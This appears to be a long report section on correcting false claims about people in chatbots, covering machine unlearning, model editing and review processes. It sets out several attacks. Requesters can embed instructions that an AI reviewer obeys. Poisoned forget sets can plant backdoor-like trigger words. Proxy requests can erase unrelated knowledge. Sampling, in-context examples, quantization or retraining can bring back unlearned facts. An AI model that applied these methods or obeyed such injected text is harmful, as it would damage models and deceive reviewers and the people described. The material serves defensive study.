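**Repeated questions.** Most unlearning tests make the model choose the most probable token every time, but chatbots pick tokens partly at random. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the worst of *k* answers to the same question. If each answer has a probability *q* of revealing the fact, the chance that at least one of *k* answers does so is

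1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If a model accuses Holmen in 1% of its answers (*q* = 1%), the chance of at least one accusation in 64 answers (*k* = 64) is 47%. For a chatbot with millions of users, *k* is effectively the number of times anyone asks, and 10,000 conversations would produce about 100 accusations.

In one example, models had to forget a news article about a Polish bus route to Hel that changed its number from 666 to 669. Three unlearned models gave nonsense or irrelevant text when they always chose the most probable token. When each model generated 64 randomly sampled answers instead, all three produced "669" at least once. One reason is that a single randomly chosen token can be enough to trigger the old answer.

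A model retrained without the article also produced "669", presumably as a guess, since the question mentions 666. So one bad answer in 64 does not prove that the old text is still in the weights, though a guess would harm Holmen just as much.

RULE, a method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, repeatedly questions the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing answers to the forget set. On TOFU, the resulting model revealed almost nothing in 128 attempts. The method might also help with invented accusations, because it trains against the model's own answers.

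A user can sometimes undo unlearning by putting examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Sondej and colleagues used NPO to remove hazardous biology facts from Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered its score from 0.495 to 0.139. When they added five other biology questions and their answers to the prompt, the score rose to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517 with the same examples.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model a little more, which may restore what it was made to forget. Sondej and colleagues did this with facts related to the forgotten ones but not identical to them. In a test on harmful answers about animal abuse, several older methods at first suppressed the answers as well as the researchers' own method did, but retraining completely reversed the older methods' suppression.

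In the biology test, a strict limit on damage to other abilities meant that NPO removed little in the first place. The figures are the average probability of each token in the correct answer:

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

**Compression.** People who run models on their own computers often round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which is called *quantization*. According to *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), this can restore a model's knowledge of the forgotten material to about 89%. Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.431 to 0.428, both values round to 0.4.

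This does not happen with every method. When Sondej and colleagues compressed the models from their biology test to four bits per weight, NPO's figure rose only from 13.7% to 14.0%, and RepSelect's did not rise.

### Why some removals last longer

RepSelect, published in June 2026, is the most encouraging result on durability so far. Sondej and colleagues looked at the directions in which a model's internal vectors vary most when it reads the forget set. These directions mostly represent things also found in ordinary text, such as common words or the general topic of viruses. Older unlearning methods concentrate much of their change in these directions, and so does retraining the model to bring the facts back. That would explain why those methods damage other abilities and why the facts are easy to recover.

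RepSelect shrinks this shared part of each change before it updates the weights. It finds the 512 strongest directions and multiplies the part of the change along direction *i* by

*λ*_min / *λ*_*i*

where *λ*_*i* is the strength of that direction and *λ*_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps only 5% of its change. What remains is mostly specific to the forget set.

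The researchers compared RepSelect with five older methods on three models and five datasets, including RWKU. After retraining, the probability of the unwanted answers had fallen further with RepSelect than with the best older method in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the drop was typically about ten times as large. Scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within two percentage points of the original scores.

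RepSelect also has a feature that might suit Holmen's case. Before removing anything, it briefly trains an add-on that makes the model produce the unwanted answers more readily, then discards it. Without this step, a story that appears only once in thousands of conversations is hard to target. But nobody seems to have tried this on an invented accusation, and the shared directions for two women called Jane Roe probably include most of what the model associates with the name.

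### Building a forget set from a name

Many unlearning methods expect the requester to supply the forget set. Holmen would then have to write out the accusations against him and send them to the company, which might leak them. In April 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called MAGE that needs only a name and, if necessary, a short description. It works like this:

1. The software asks the model ten times for short statements about the person. It picks out the people, works, dates and other items in each reply and keeps those that appear in at least two of the ten.
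2. It asks how each of these items relates to the person, and keeps the new items that come up often enough. The result is a network in which stronger links mean that the model mentions two items together more often.
3. It takes 200 random walks through the network, starting from the person. The walks favour strong links but avoid going over the same items too often.
4. For each pair of neighbouring items on a walk, the model writes one sentence about the person and turns it into a question with the person's name as the answer, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" for Taylor Swift. These questions form the forget set.
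5. Other walks avoid the person and produce questions about related people, such as Ed Sheeran. The company can use these as a retain set.
6. The company then applies gradient ascent, NPO or another method.

Building the network for a famous person took an average of 88 rounds of questions, or up to 880 questions to the model. It took only about 14 rounds for one of TOFU's invented authors.

The table shows results for eight famous people with Llama 2 7B and NPO. It compares MAGE with a forget set that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia and with one that the model wrote when the researchers simply asked it for questions and answers.

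| Forget set | Person to forget | Related subjects | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 69.0 | 40.6 |
| From Wikipedia | 36.9 | 45.3 | 15.3 |
| From simple questioning | 68.4 | 67.9 | 46.6 |
| MAGE | 33.0 | 40.4 | 16.6 |

MAGE used no outside text and still removed slightly more of the model's knowledge about the person than the Wikipedia version did, which is impressive. But the model still gave about half of what it had known about the person, and it lost more than half of its general trivia. Gradient ascent with a retain set did less damage to related subjects, which scored 58.4, but the score for the person was still 48.6. These figures do not yet justify using the method in a chatbot that millions of people rely on.

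MAGE would also need changes to handle correction requests. It removes a whole person, while the accountant wants to remove only one statement, so the company would have to keep only the walks that touch the accusation. Before that step, the software would discard as noise an accusation that appears in one reply out of ten. Since the answer to every question in the forget set is the person's name, the training also makes "Jane Roe" a less likely answer even when somebody asks who the convicted woman is.

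Even so, it is sensible to let the company build the forget set. A reviewer can check a name and a one-sentence description much more easily than a long file from a stranger, which may contain other people's information or text designed to damage the model. But an impostor could still submit someone else's name.

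## Requests designed to damage or steer the model

A correction request can be dangerous even when the requester is who they claim to be and the complaint is true. A saboteur with a valid passport could report a real error but word the request so that it misleads an AI reviewer or makes an unlearning method damage the model. Most experiments on such attacks concern unlearning, and many used image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Image classifiers are much simpler than chatbots, so these experiments show what can go wrong but not how likely it is.

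### Text that an AI reviewer obeys

A company with thousands of requests may have a language model summarise each one or recommend a decision. The model receives the company's instructions and the requester's text as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from evidence. A requester could therefore add an instruction to treat the claim as verified, either in the request itself or in an uploaded document or linked web page that they control.

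One proposed defence is to replace free text with fixed fields, such as the disputed claim, a type of error from a list, and a court case number. Ordinary software can look up a case number without reading anyone's explanation. But the accountant can't easily explain that another woman has her name by ticking boxes. For cases like hers, the company could keep a free-text box but use the model only to sort requests into categories, and have a person decide them. A manipulated model could send a request to the wrong queue but could not approve it.

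Hostile text does more harm if it gets into a stored correction, because it then reaches every relevant conversation, and commercial models mostly accept what a record contains. Suppose the accountant proposes the record "Jane Roe has no conviction and is the most trusted accountant in Leeds." The statement about the conviction corrects an error, but the rest is an advertisement that users would take for the chatbot's own view.

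The reviewer should therefore write the record from facts they have checked and never paste in the requester's wording. Honest requesters lose some control over how the chatbot describes them, so the company should let them see the draft and object to it.

### Forget sets that damage the model

Unlearning lets hostile text affect more of a model's answers because it changes weights that are used for every answer. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a company trains on a forget set that the requester wrote. Unlearned models often keep the information and learn to treat words from the forget set as a cue to respond as if they lacked it.

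*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned a book called "Watermelon on the Moon". If a user asks both who wrote the book and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail to answer either question. The paper compares this effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

An attacker can exploit it by making an everyday word, such as "please", unusually common in the forget set, so that the word becomes part of the cue. Ren and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which had to forget 10% of the invented authors in TOFU. The table shows how much of the right answer Llama gave, from 0 to 1, when a question it should still answer contained the everyday word.

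| Unlearning method | Honest forget set | Hostile forget set | Hostile forget set, with the researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

The attacked Llama models did slightly better than the honestly unlearned ones on questions without the word, so a routine test would not have revealed a problem.

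Two standard defences against poisoned training data did poorly. Discarding the forget-set items that the model predicted least well left Llama's average score at 0.34 when the word was present. Further training on clean text raised it to 0.54, but also brought back some of the forgotten material.

The researchers' defence adds examples that combine a question from the forget set with an ordinary question, and trains the model to answer the ordinary one. It worked well on Llama but less well on Mistral, where the score with NPO rose only from 0.01 to 0.20, compared with 0.56 after an honest request. The defence can also make removal less thorough. With gradient ascent, Llama's score on the material it was meant to forget rose from 0.01 to 0.20.

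If the company builds the forget set itself, as in MAGE, the requester has no text to tamper with. Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed MAGE partly for this reason. They tested how well it makes a model forget but did not test how well it resists attacks.

A company might also refuse requests to unlearn anything that was not in the training data. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that accepting such requests can damage image classifiers. Requests to remove at most 100 specially altered pictures reduced accuracy to 3.6% on a set with ten categories, where guessing would score 10%. An attacker who could measure the classifier's errors but not see its weights still reduced accuracy to 8.5%.

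The researchers then tried six ways of checking whether the pictures came from the training data. None could stop disguised attacks without seriously interfering with valid requests. A chatbot company using such a check would also have to refuse requests like Holmen's, because the murder story about him was probably never in ChatGPT's training text.

Forgetting genuine training data can also damage a model if the company uses a quick, approximate unlearning method. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) made image classifiers forget 25 pictures. The accuracy of one classifier, which recognised handwritten digits, fell from 99% to 90% when the pictures were all of a single digit. It fell to 12% when the researchers instead used the classifier's own scores to choose the most damaging pictures. Retraining from scratch without those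 pictures kept accuracy at almost 99%, but retraining a large language model for each request would be far too expensive.

They also tested a remedy called *healing*, which trains the damaged classifier on the remaining pictures plus replacements similar to the deleted ones. Five rounds raised the accuracy of the worst-affected classifier from 12% to 88%. Randomly chosen replacements raised it to 93%, so the extra training probably helped more than the similarity. Similar replacements would also be a bad choice for correction requests, because they would bring back some of what the company removed, for example by replacing one murder accusation against Holmen with another.

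In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, including some that write out their reasoning. They tried to make the models give wrong answers with convincing explanations. In one example, a model that had correctly judged a text as negative called it positive after unlearning, and cited the word "superior" as evidence. Their tampering with examples in the forget set, which made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, succeeded about three times as often as random tampering. They did not test a defence. An individual could hardly control 5% of a large chatbot's training data, but a group might control that much of a small, specialised data set.

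### Removing one thing by asking to remove another

An attacker can also do damage without writing any hostile text. A language model represents different people and things with partly overlapping vectors, so unlearning one can damage what the model knows about another. The attacker picks a target and asks the company to remove other things whose vectors overlap strongly with the target's. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this a proxy attack in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. Letting the company write the forget set does not help, because the attacker only needs to submit names.

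The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on general facts, medical terms and demographic groups. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table averages the results over the three subjects and two unlearning methods. The last column shows the effect of a defence they designed.

| Model and what the questions were about | Before | After the attack | After the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
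| Llama, targets that no request named | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Llama, things named in the requests | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Llama, unrelated things | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, targets that no request named | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, things named in the requests | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, unrelated things | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

After one attack, a model answered "What is Nintendo?" by repeating the word "known". More often, the damaged models gave fluent answers about something else.

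Across both models, the attack lowered the targets' scores by 0.33 on average. Random requests of the same size lowered them by only 0.05, so honest requests should usually do much less damage. A reviewer would struggle to tell the attack from honest requests, because the names in its requests shared almost no spelling with the targets and were only moderately similar in meaning.

The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's weights. When the researchers chose their requests by studying a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family instead, Qwen's scores for the targets still fell by 0.09 to 0.17.

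However, the attacker in these experiments could choose from as many as 100,000 people and things. With that many, the researchers found suitable requests against 1,069 medical terms, compared with 273 when they had only 10,000. If a company accepts only requests that people make about themselves, an attacker can use only people they can recruit or impersonate. This should make the attack much harder, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

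The researchers' defence starts with a list of items the company wants to protect. Before unlearning, the software checks whether the vectors for these items overlap with the vectors for the items in the request. After unlearning, it retrains the model on the protected items at risk, while continuing to suppress what the requester wanted removed.

In Llama, this restored most of the damaged knowledge but undid about two fifths of the requested removal. An honest requester whose vectors overlap with Nintendo's would therefore get a worse result than other people. The defence also favours famous names, because a company is much more likely to put Nintendo on its list than Jane Roe the violinist.

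### Requests that do harm only together

Several people can split an attack so that each request looks harmless. When Li, Zhu and colleagues used one proxy against each demographic target, Llama's score fell by 0.12. When they used sixteen proxies per target, which sixteen people could have submitted separately, it fell by 0.42.

Damage can also build up when no one intends it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that most methods do more harm as requests accumulate, often reducing performance by much more than 3% with each request. Even at 3%, only about 54% of the original performance (0.97²⁰) would remain after 20 requests.

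*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) shows mathematically why sharing information helps attackers. Suppose a data set contains two kinds of example, equally common on average, and the model answers correctly about each kind as long as one example of it remains. The attackers may delete as many examples as each kind has on average, so they have about a 50% chance of being able to delete every example of a given kind.

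Someone who cannot see the data has to guess which kind to delete, and succeeds half the time. A group that pools its information chooses the smaller kind and fails only if both kinds are too large, so it succeeds with probability 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾. On average, the group does 1.5 times as much damage as someone who guesses.

They also ran experiments on an image classifier, deleting 9,000 of its 25,000 training pictures and retraining it from scratch:

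| How the attackers chose pictures | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| By estimated value to the classifier, in a fixed order | 81.6% |
| By estimated value, recalculated as deletions proceeded | 62.7% |

The drop in the last row is large, but so is the share of data deleted (36%). The unlearning method also matters. With an approximate method called SCRUB, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all.

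There is little evidence that processing requests in delayed batches would stop a serious attack, although it would prevent attackers from studying each update before choosing their next request. The attackers who benefited from recalculating knew all the training data. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that such a group, given unlimited computing power, gains nothing from seeing the updates if the company retrains from scratch, because it can work out the best deletions in advance. Simulated attackers who relied on the classifier's outputs did about equally well with or without updates.

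Processing requests in batches can also harm honest people. In one of the paper's examples, Bob checks a model before its release, finds that it does not reveal his personal information, and makes no request. The company then processes everyone else's requests together and publishes the weights. The updated model reveals Bob's information, and he can no longer do anything about it. A company that uses batches should let people check the updated model before it publishes the weights. It should also apply a filter or stored correction immediately, so that someone like Holmen does not have to wait for the next batch.

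Coordinated requests can hide information even if the company never changes the model's weights. Suppose an inquiry criticised six surgeons at a clinic, and each asks the company to stop mentioning their part in it. One played a minor role, another has retired, and each request seems reasonable on its own. If the company grants all six, the chatbot may have little left to tell a patient who asks about the inquiry.

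The reviewer should therefore see earlier requests about the same event or article. But similar requests don't prove an attack. Six people falsely accused in the same article may well share a lawyer, and a company that automatically delays all their requests would penalize them for getting help.

### Learning from the company's replies

Someone can use a correction request to find out what information a model holds about another person. If an impostor writes in an accountant's name and the company replies that it has removed a statement that she was convicted of embezzlement, the impostor learns of an accusation they may not have known about. Even a reply that the company found nothing to correct gives the impostor some information about what the model says about her.

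Until the company has confirmed who is asking, it should send everyone the same acknowledgement. After that, the GDPR requires the company to tell the requester what it has done. The delay is hardest on people who cannot easily prove their identity, because they wait longer to find out whether there is a problem.

A stored correction can leak information too. A user might ask the chatbot whether Jane Roe has a correction on file and receive the accusation along with its denial. The record should contain no more detail than it needs, and the software should not insert the record when a user asks a general question about whether one exists.

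Unlearning can leave clues about what was removed, which someone can look for by comparing the model's answers from before and after an update. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe earlier studies in which attackers compared the original and unlearned models to reconstruct deleted data. The comparison also made it easier to tell whether other data, which nobody had asked to remove, had been in the training set. The danger is greatest with open models, because anyone can download both versions. Batching may be more useful against these attacks, since combining many people's removals in one update should make it harder to link a change to one person.

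An attacker may be able to recover removed information from the unlearned model alone. According to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), existing unlearning methods stop models from stating sensitive information but leave it in their internal vectors. The paper introduces PARS, a method that trains against this leakage and did better than older methods against several kinds of attack.

Liars can also use the company's replies to learn how to get past the reviewer. If the company explains which document exposed a false claim, the requester may submit a better forgery next time. A shorter explanation, such as "a court record contradicts your request", gives an honest person enough to respond to.

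### Choosing defences

The best precaution is to change the weights as rarely as possible. None of the unlearning attacks work if the company answers a request with a stored correction. The table lists the other main defences.

| Defence | What it protects against | Evidence | Cost to honest requesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Instructions to an AI reviewer | Proposed | Unusual cases are harder to explain |
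| Records and forget sets written by the company | Hostile text | Proposed; the MAGE experiments tested only forgetting | The company may misunderstand the complaint |
| Training on mixed questions | Everyday words that trigger ignorance | Tested on 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models | Removal may be less thorough |
| Restoring protected knowledge | Proxy attacks | Tested on 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models | Part of the removal may be undone |
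| Limits on each request | Proxy attacks and large hostile forget sets | Partly tested on language models | Several requests may be necessary |
| Trial on a copy | Damage to the model | Partly tested on language models | A longer wait |
| Human approval | Instructions to an AI reviewer and coordinated requests | Proposed | A longer wait |
| Delayed batches | Attackers who study each update | Weak support from image classifiers | A longer wait and less chance to react |
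| Identical first replies | Probing | Proposed | Less information at first |

Limiting what each request can be about works better than weakening the unlearning. Li, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of training rounds in a proxy attack on Llama. With gradient ascent, one round lowered the target's score by 0.07 and the score for the things named in the request by 0.03. Eight rounds lowered them by 0.86 and 0.80. Unlearning that is gentle enough to protect the target therefore also fails to remove what the requester asked for. It makes more sense to accept only claims about the requester, and only a few at a time.

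In a trial, the company applies a change to a copy of the model and compares the copy's answers with the original's before releasing the change. The test questions should be worded like real users' questions, including words such as "please". In the proxy experiments, checking the answers to one question about each item missed 25% to 35% of the protected items that the vector comparison had flagged as at risk. Asking three questions about each item reduced this to between 5% and 18%. Some of the flagged items may not have been damaged, so the true miss rate could be lower.

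A trial should also check how confident the model is. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes deletion requests designed to distort an image classifier's confidence without changing its answers. On one set of pictures, the requests raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10 to 34 percentage points, while random deletions did not change it. Two existing defences failed to stop the attack. If a similar attack works on chatbots, a model could still name the right surgeon but become far too confident in a doubtful allegation against her.

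Human approval helps most against attacks that easily fool software. A person is unlikely to obey an instruction addressed to an AI reviewer, and may notice that six requests concern the same clinic. But a person would probably approve a proxy attack, because nobody can see overlapping vectors by reading a list of names. The company should therefore require both human approval and a trial before it replaces a claim or changes the weights.

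## Handling many corrections and keeping them through retraining

Methods that work for one correction may not work for a hundred thousand. Reviewers have less time for each request, and edits to the same weights interfere with one another. The next model also starts without any of these edits.

### How many requests to expect

The largest published count of correction requests is in OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which covers users worldwide despite its title. OpenAI received 76,626 requests in 2024, about 210 a day. It completed 75,560 of them at least in part, denied 1,066, and responded in less than 72 hours on average. In June 2026 the page still showed only the 2024 figures.

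Most of these requests probably had nothing to do with what ChatGPT says about people. OpenAI says it may deny a request if it cannot verify "the account", which suggests that many users wanted to fix their account details, such as a misspelled name. OpenAI could hardly have investigated 76,626 disputed claims and granted almost 99% of them that quickly. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reports no correction requests for 2025, but it counted only people who contacted its privacy team and identified themselves as Californians.

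Google's delisting requests are a better guide, because they come from people who object to what others can read about them. By February 2018, less than four years after the court ruling that created the right, Google had received 655,000 requests covering almost 2.5 million links, and it removed 43.4% of the links, according to Fortune (2018). That is nearly four links per request, so the 3.2 million delistings sought by May 2019 were probably links, not requests. Demand is still growing in at least one country, Poland, where Polskie Radio reports that requests rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025 and that Google approves about half.

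### Complaints written with AI

Chatbots have made complaints much easier to write. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases, up from 11,091 the year before, and notes that many complainants had used AI. Some cases were only requests for advice, and 3,385 went on to complaint handling. The commission closed 11,734 cases, so its backlog grew by more than 4,400, and people waited longer for replies.

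The Data Protection Commission accepts that AI can help people write clearly, but warns that it often produces "inaccurate or invalid requests". It also finds that most complaints about access to data arise from another dispute, such as one with an employer or over money. Correction requests may well be similar. A requester in a lawsuit can be honest, but has a reason to leave things out.

Complaints to the separate regulator for the EU's own institutions rose even more sharply, from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025. According to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, the regulator links the rise to AI tools and rejects most of the complaints as inadmissible.

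Automated requests can make even the counts unreliable. In July 2017 Google removed spam submitted by automated systems from its delisting statistics, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*. The problem can be much larger in copyright, where Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, many of them for pages it had never indexed, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One company, Link-Busters, sent most of the new requests.

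Correction requests are unlikely to number in the billions, because each one concerns a particular person who may have to prove their identity. But an AI company should expect long, fluent letters that take a minute to generate and an hour to check. The Irish commissioners now advise people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). A form with a strict word limit would also keep requests short.

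### What small error rates add up to

Suppose a company receives 100,000 correction requests in a year and 2% of them are dishonest. If its reviewers catch 95% of the dishonest requests and wrongly refuse 3% of the honest ones, they will accept 100 dishonest requests and refuse 2,940 honest ones. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly accurate process can still fail thousands of people.

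The reviewers refuse 1,900 of the 2,000 dishonest requests and grant the other 100. They also refuse 2,940 of the 98,000 honest requests, so 61% of their 4,840 refusals are mistakes. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Dishonest share | Dishonest requests caught | Honest requests refused | Bad requests granted | Good requests refused | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
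| 2% | 95% | 3% | 100 | 2,940 | 61% |
| 2% | 99% | 10% | 20 | 9,800 | 83% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 400 | 980 | 38% |
| 20% | 95% | 3% | 1,000 | 2,400 | 11% |

Nobody knows what share of requests are dishonest. About a quarter of the court orders Volokh examined looked suspicious, so 20% is plausible for requests that rely on such documents.

Whether mistaken refusals or mistaken grants do more harm depends on the share of requests that are dishonest. If leaving a false claim in place does a harm of 10 and hiding a true one does a harm of 4, the mistaken refusals in the first row do a total harm of 29,400 and the mistaken grants only 400. Even if every dishonest request hid something as serious as a surgeon's record of injuring patients, with a harm of 30, the total for the grants would be only 3,000. If 20% of requests were dishonest, with the same harm of 30 each, the total would be 30,000 for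 the grants and 24,000 for the refusals. A company that has not estimated how many of its requesters lie cannot tell whether its reviewers are too strict or too lenient. It could estimate this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of a few hundred requests, including ones it has granted.

Appeals help many honest people while letting through relatively few additional bad requests. If a second reviewer looks at all 4,840 refusals and reverses 90% of the mistaken ones and 5% of the correct ones, the number of good requests refused falls from 2,940 to 294, while the number of bad requests granted rises from 100 to 195.

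Dishonest people can try again too. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and no reviewer knows about the earlier ones, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Reviewers should therefore see the earlier attempts and require new evidence for each new one.

Careful review is also expensive. At half an hour per request, 100,000 requests take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 31 full-time reviewers. At two hours per request, the company needs about 125 reviewers. If the number of requests doubles and the company doesn't hire more reviewers, they have half as long for each request and are more likely to miss forged evidence.

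### When edits pile up in the weights

With the numbers in the first row, the company grants about 95,000 requests a year, or 260 a day. If it edited the model's weights for each one, it would soon make more edits than most editing methods can handle.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) described two phases of decline in a model that is edited repeatedly. At first, the model slowly forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly stops producing coherent text, and further edits no longer work.

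In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test called WikiBigEdit. They compared copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the new or changed entries into 506,035 questions with answers. They then updated five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in eight rounds.

ROME and MEMIT ruined Llama 2 7B within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which stores edited copies of some weights separately, lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits it was no more accurate than the unedited model.

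The researchers also tried three simpler approaches on the full set of questions. One was retrieval: the software stored every question with its answer and put the two most similar pairs into the prompt. Another was ordinary further training on each round of facts, using a small set of added weights. The third added a *merge* after each round, which averages the old and new weights:

new model = 0.75 × weights before the round + 0.25 × weights after it

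This gives up some of each round's learning to protect what the model learned before. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Approach | Updated facts | Same facts, reworded | Questions that combine two facts | Similar facts that had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45% | 43% | 40% | 45% |
| Retrieval | 97% | 84% | 49% | 54% |
| Further training | 53% | 47% | 37% | 38% |
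| Further training with merging | 63% | 58% | 47% | 56% |

Retrieval did best by far on the updated facts, but its 97% score is only for questions worded exactly as stored. It got worse at answering reworded questions about older facts as the store filled with newer entries. For questions that required two facts, it found both only about 10% of the time.

Merging did surprisingly well for such a simple method. Training without merging was better at first, but fell behind after about 100,000 updates. Even so, a company that told 95,000 people it had corrected its model, and was right about 63% of them, would have misinformed about 35,000 people.

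The Wikidata entries also differ from complaints because Thede and colleagues left out every case in which the same name and the same kind of fact led to more than one answer. That is reasonable for a test of memory, but it excludes cases like the two people named Jane Roe.

### Newer methods that last longer

AlphaEdit keeps working after more edits than MEMIT. When Jung and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with LightEdit, AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 91% of the ZSRE questions after 1,000 edits made one after another, while MEMIT had already dropped to zero. But AlphaEdit left only 38% of other answers unchanged.

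In the main comparison in *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited 8,000 facts into each model, changing the weights separately for each fact. Earlier studies usually edited that many facts in batches of 20 or 100, so the weights changed only 400 or 80 times. HiEdit, their own method, uses two small networks trained beforehand. One picks the layers to change for each fact, and the other calculates the change. HiEdit alters about half of the layers that RLEdit, a comparable older method, would alter.

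The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on ZsRE. The fourth column shows how well the model still answered questions about the first facts it received.

| Method | New answer | New answer, reworded question | First facts edited | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 37% | 36% | 38% | 39% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| AlphaEdit | 16% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
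| RLEdit | 81% | 79% | 71% | 43% |
| HiEdit | 82% | 80% | 75% | 48% |

HiEdit also largely preserved the model's general abilities, as measured by six language tests. After 10,000 edits, the model scored about as well as its unedited version on most of the tests, and it still scored well after 20,000. With most older methods, scores dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

This is progress, but HiEdit's results look much worse on CounterFact. With strict scoring, it gave the new answer in only 32% of cases and kept 23% of the earliest edits. Accuracy on other facts fell from 22% to 11%. A company that granted 260 requests a day would reach 8,000 edits in a month.

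These tests all use short facts, while a correction like Brian Hood's is a story. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a test closer to his case in *EvoEdit*, with 16,835 edits written as ordinary passages. The questions range from filling in a missing word to working out how long somebody held a job.

### What further training does to an edit

Companies often retrain a model after editing it, for example to improve its coding, and their customers fine-tune their own copies. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on contracts that never mention Jane Roe, the firm's copy could still lose the correction about her.

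In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tested whether facts edited into GPT-2 XL survive further training. They edited in 50 facts, then trained the model on web text, other facts, film reviews or general instructions, after removing anything related to the edits. The edited facts disappeared more often than facts the model had learned in pretraining. The model retained about 80% of a sample of those original facts both just after the edits and after the extra training.

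ROME and MEMIT lost the most edits in three of the four kinds of training. In the fourth, which used short factual statements like the edits themselves, ROME kept the most. MALMEN's edits were the most durable overall. It uses a second network to calculate the changes to the model.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, with 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave the new answer after 1,000 edits from zsRE, before and after training on unrelated commonsense questions. LoRA and DoRA are popular methods that train a small set of added weights.

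| Editing method | Before further training | After LoRA | After DoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 51% | 47% | 46% | 10% |
| AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 52% | 24% |
| MEND | 71% | not given | 53% | not given |

AlphaEdit's strength is that it puts edits in little-used directions, but this also seems to leave them vulnerable to later training. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can freely overwrite those directions because doing so barely affects the answers the training is meant to improve.

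The damage varies a lot between models. In GPT-J, an older model, training all the weights lowered AlphaEdit's success rate after 1,000 edits from 99.3% to only 99.0%, while LoRA lowered it to 84.7%. Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern, so a company cannot rely on a general rule about which kind of training is safe and has to check its own model.

Freezing the layers that hold the edits has had mixed results in protecting them during retraining. Wen and Zhang found that when they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48 in GPT-2 XL, edited facts survived as well as original ones. But Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training every layer. The two studies used different models and froze different layers, so freezing may still help in some cases, but it would be risky to promise the accountant that it will.

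Further training doesn't reliably remove a bad edit either. If the convicted Jane Roe fooled the reviewers and the company used AlphaEdit, her lie would have about an even chance of surviving, judging by the figures for LoRA.

A stored correction is outside the model's weights, so training cannot erase it. Training can still change how readily the model follows the correction, so the company should test this after every update.

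### Why a new model needs every correction again

When a company trains a new model from scratch, the old edits are lost. It cannot copy them across, because each edit changes particular numbers in a particular model. The vector that represents "Jane Roe" in the old model does not represent her in the new one, even if both have the same number of layers.

The false claim may also return after retraining, because the new training text may include copies of it that other sites have made since the last model was trained, or the old model's own answers if users have posted them online.

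The company therefore needs a list of corrections that does not depend on any model. Each entry should contain the disputed claim, the approved wording, details that distinguish the person from namesakes, the date of the last check and a set of test questions. When a new model is ready, the company can then work through the list:

1. Ask the new model the test questions several times each, with the correction switched off.
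2. Connect the stored corrections and ask again.
3. Rewrite records that the new model ignores or misreads.
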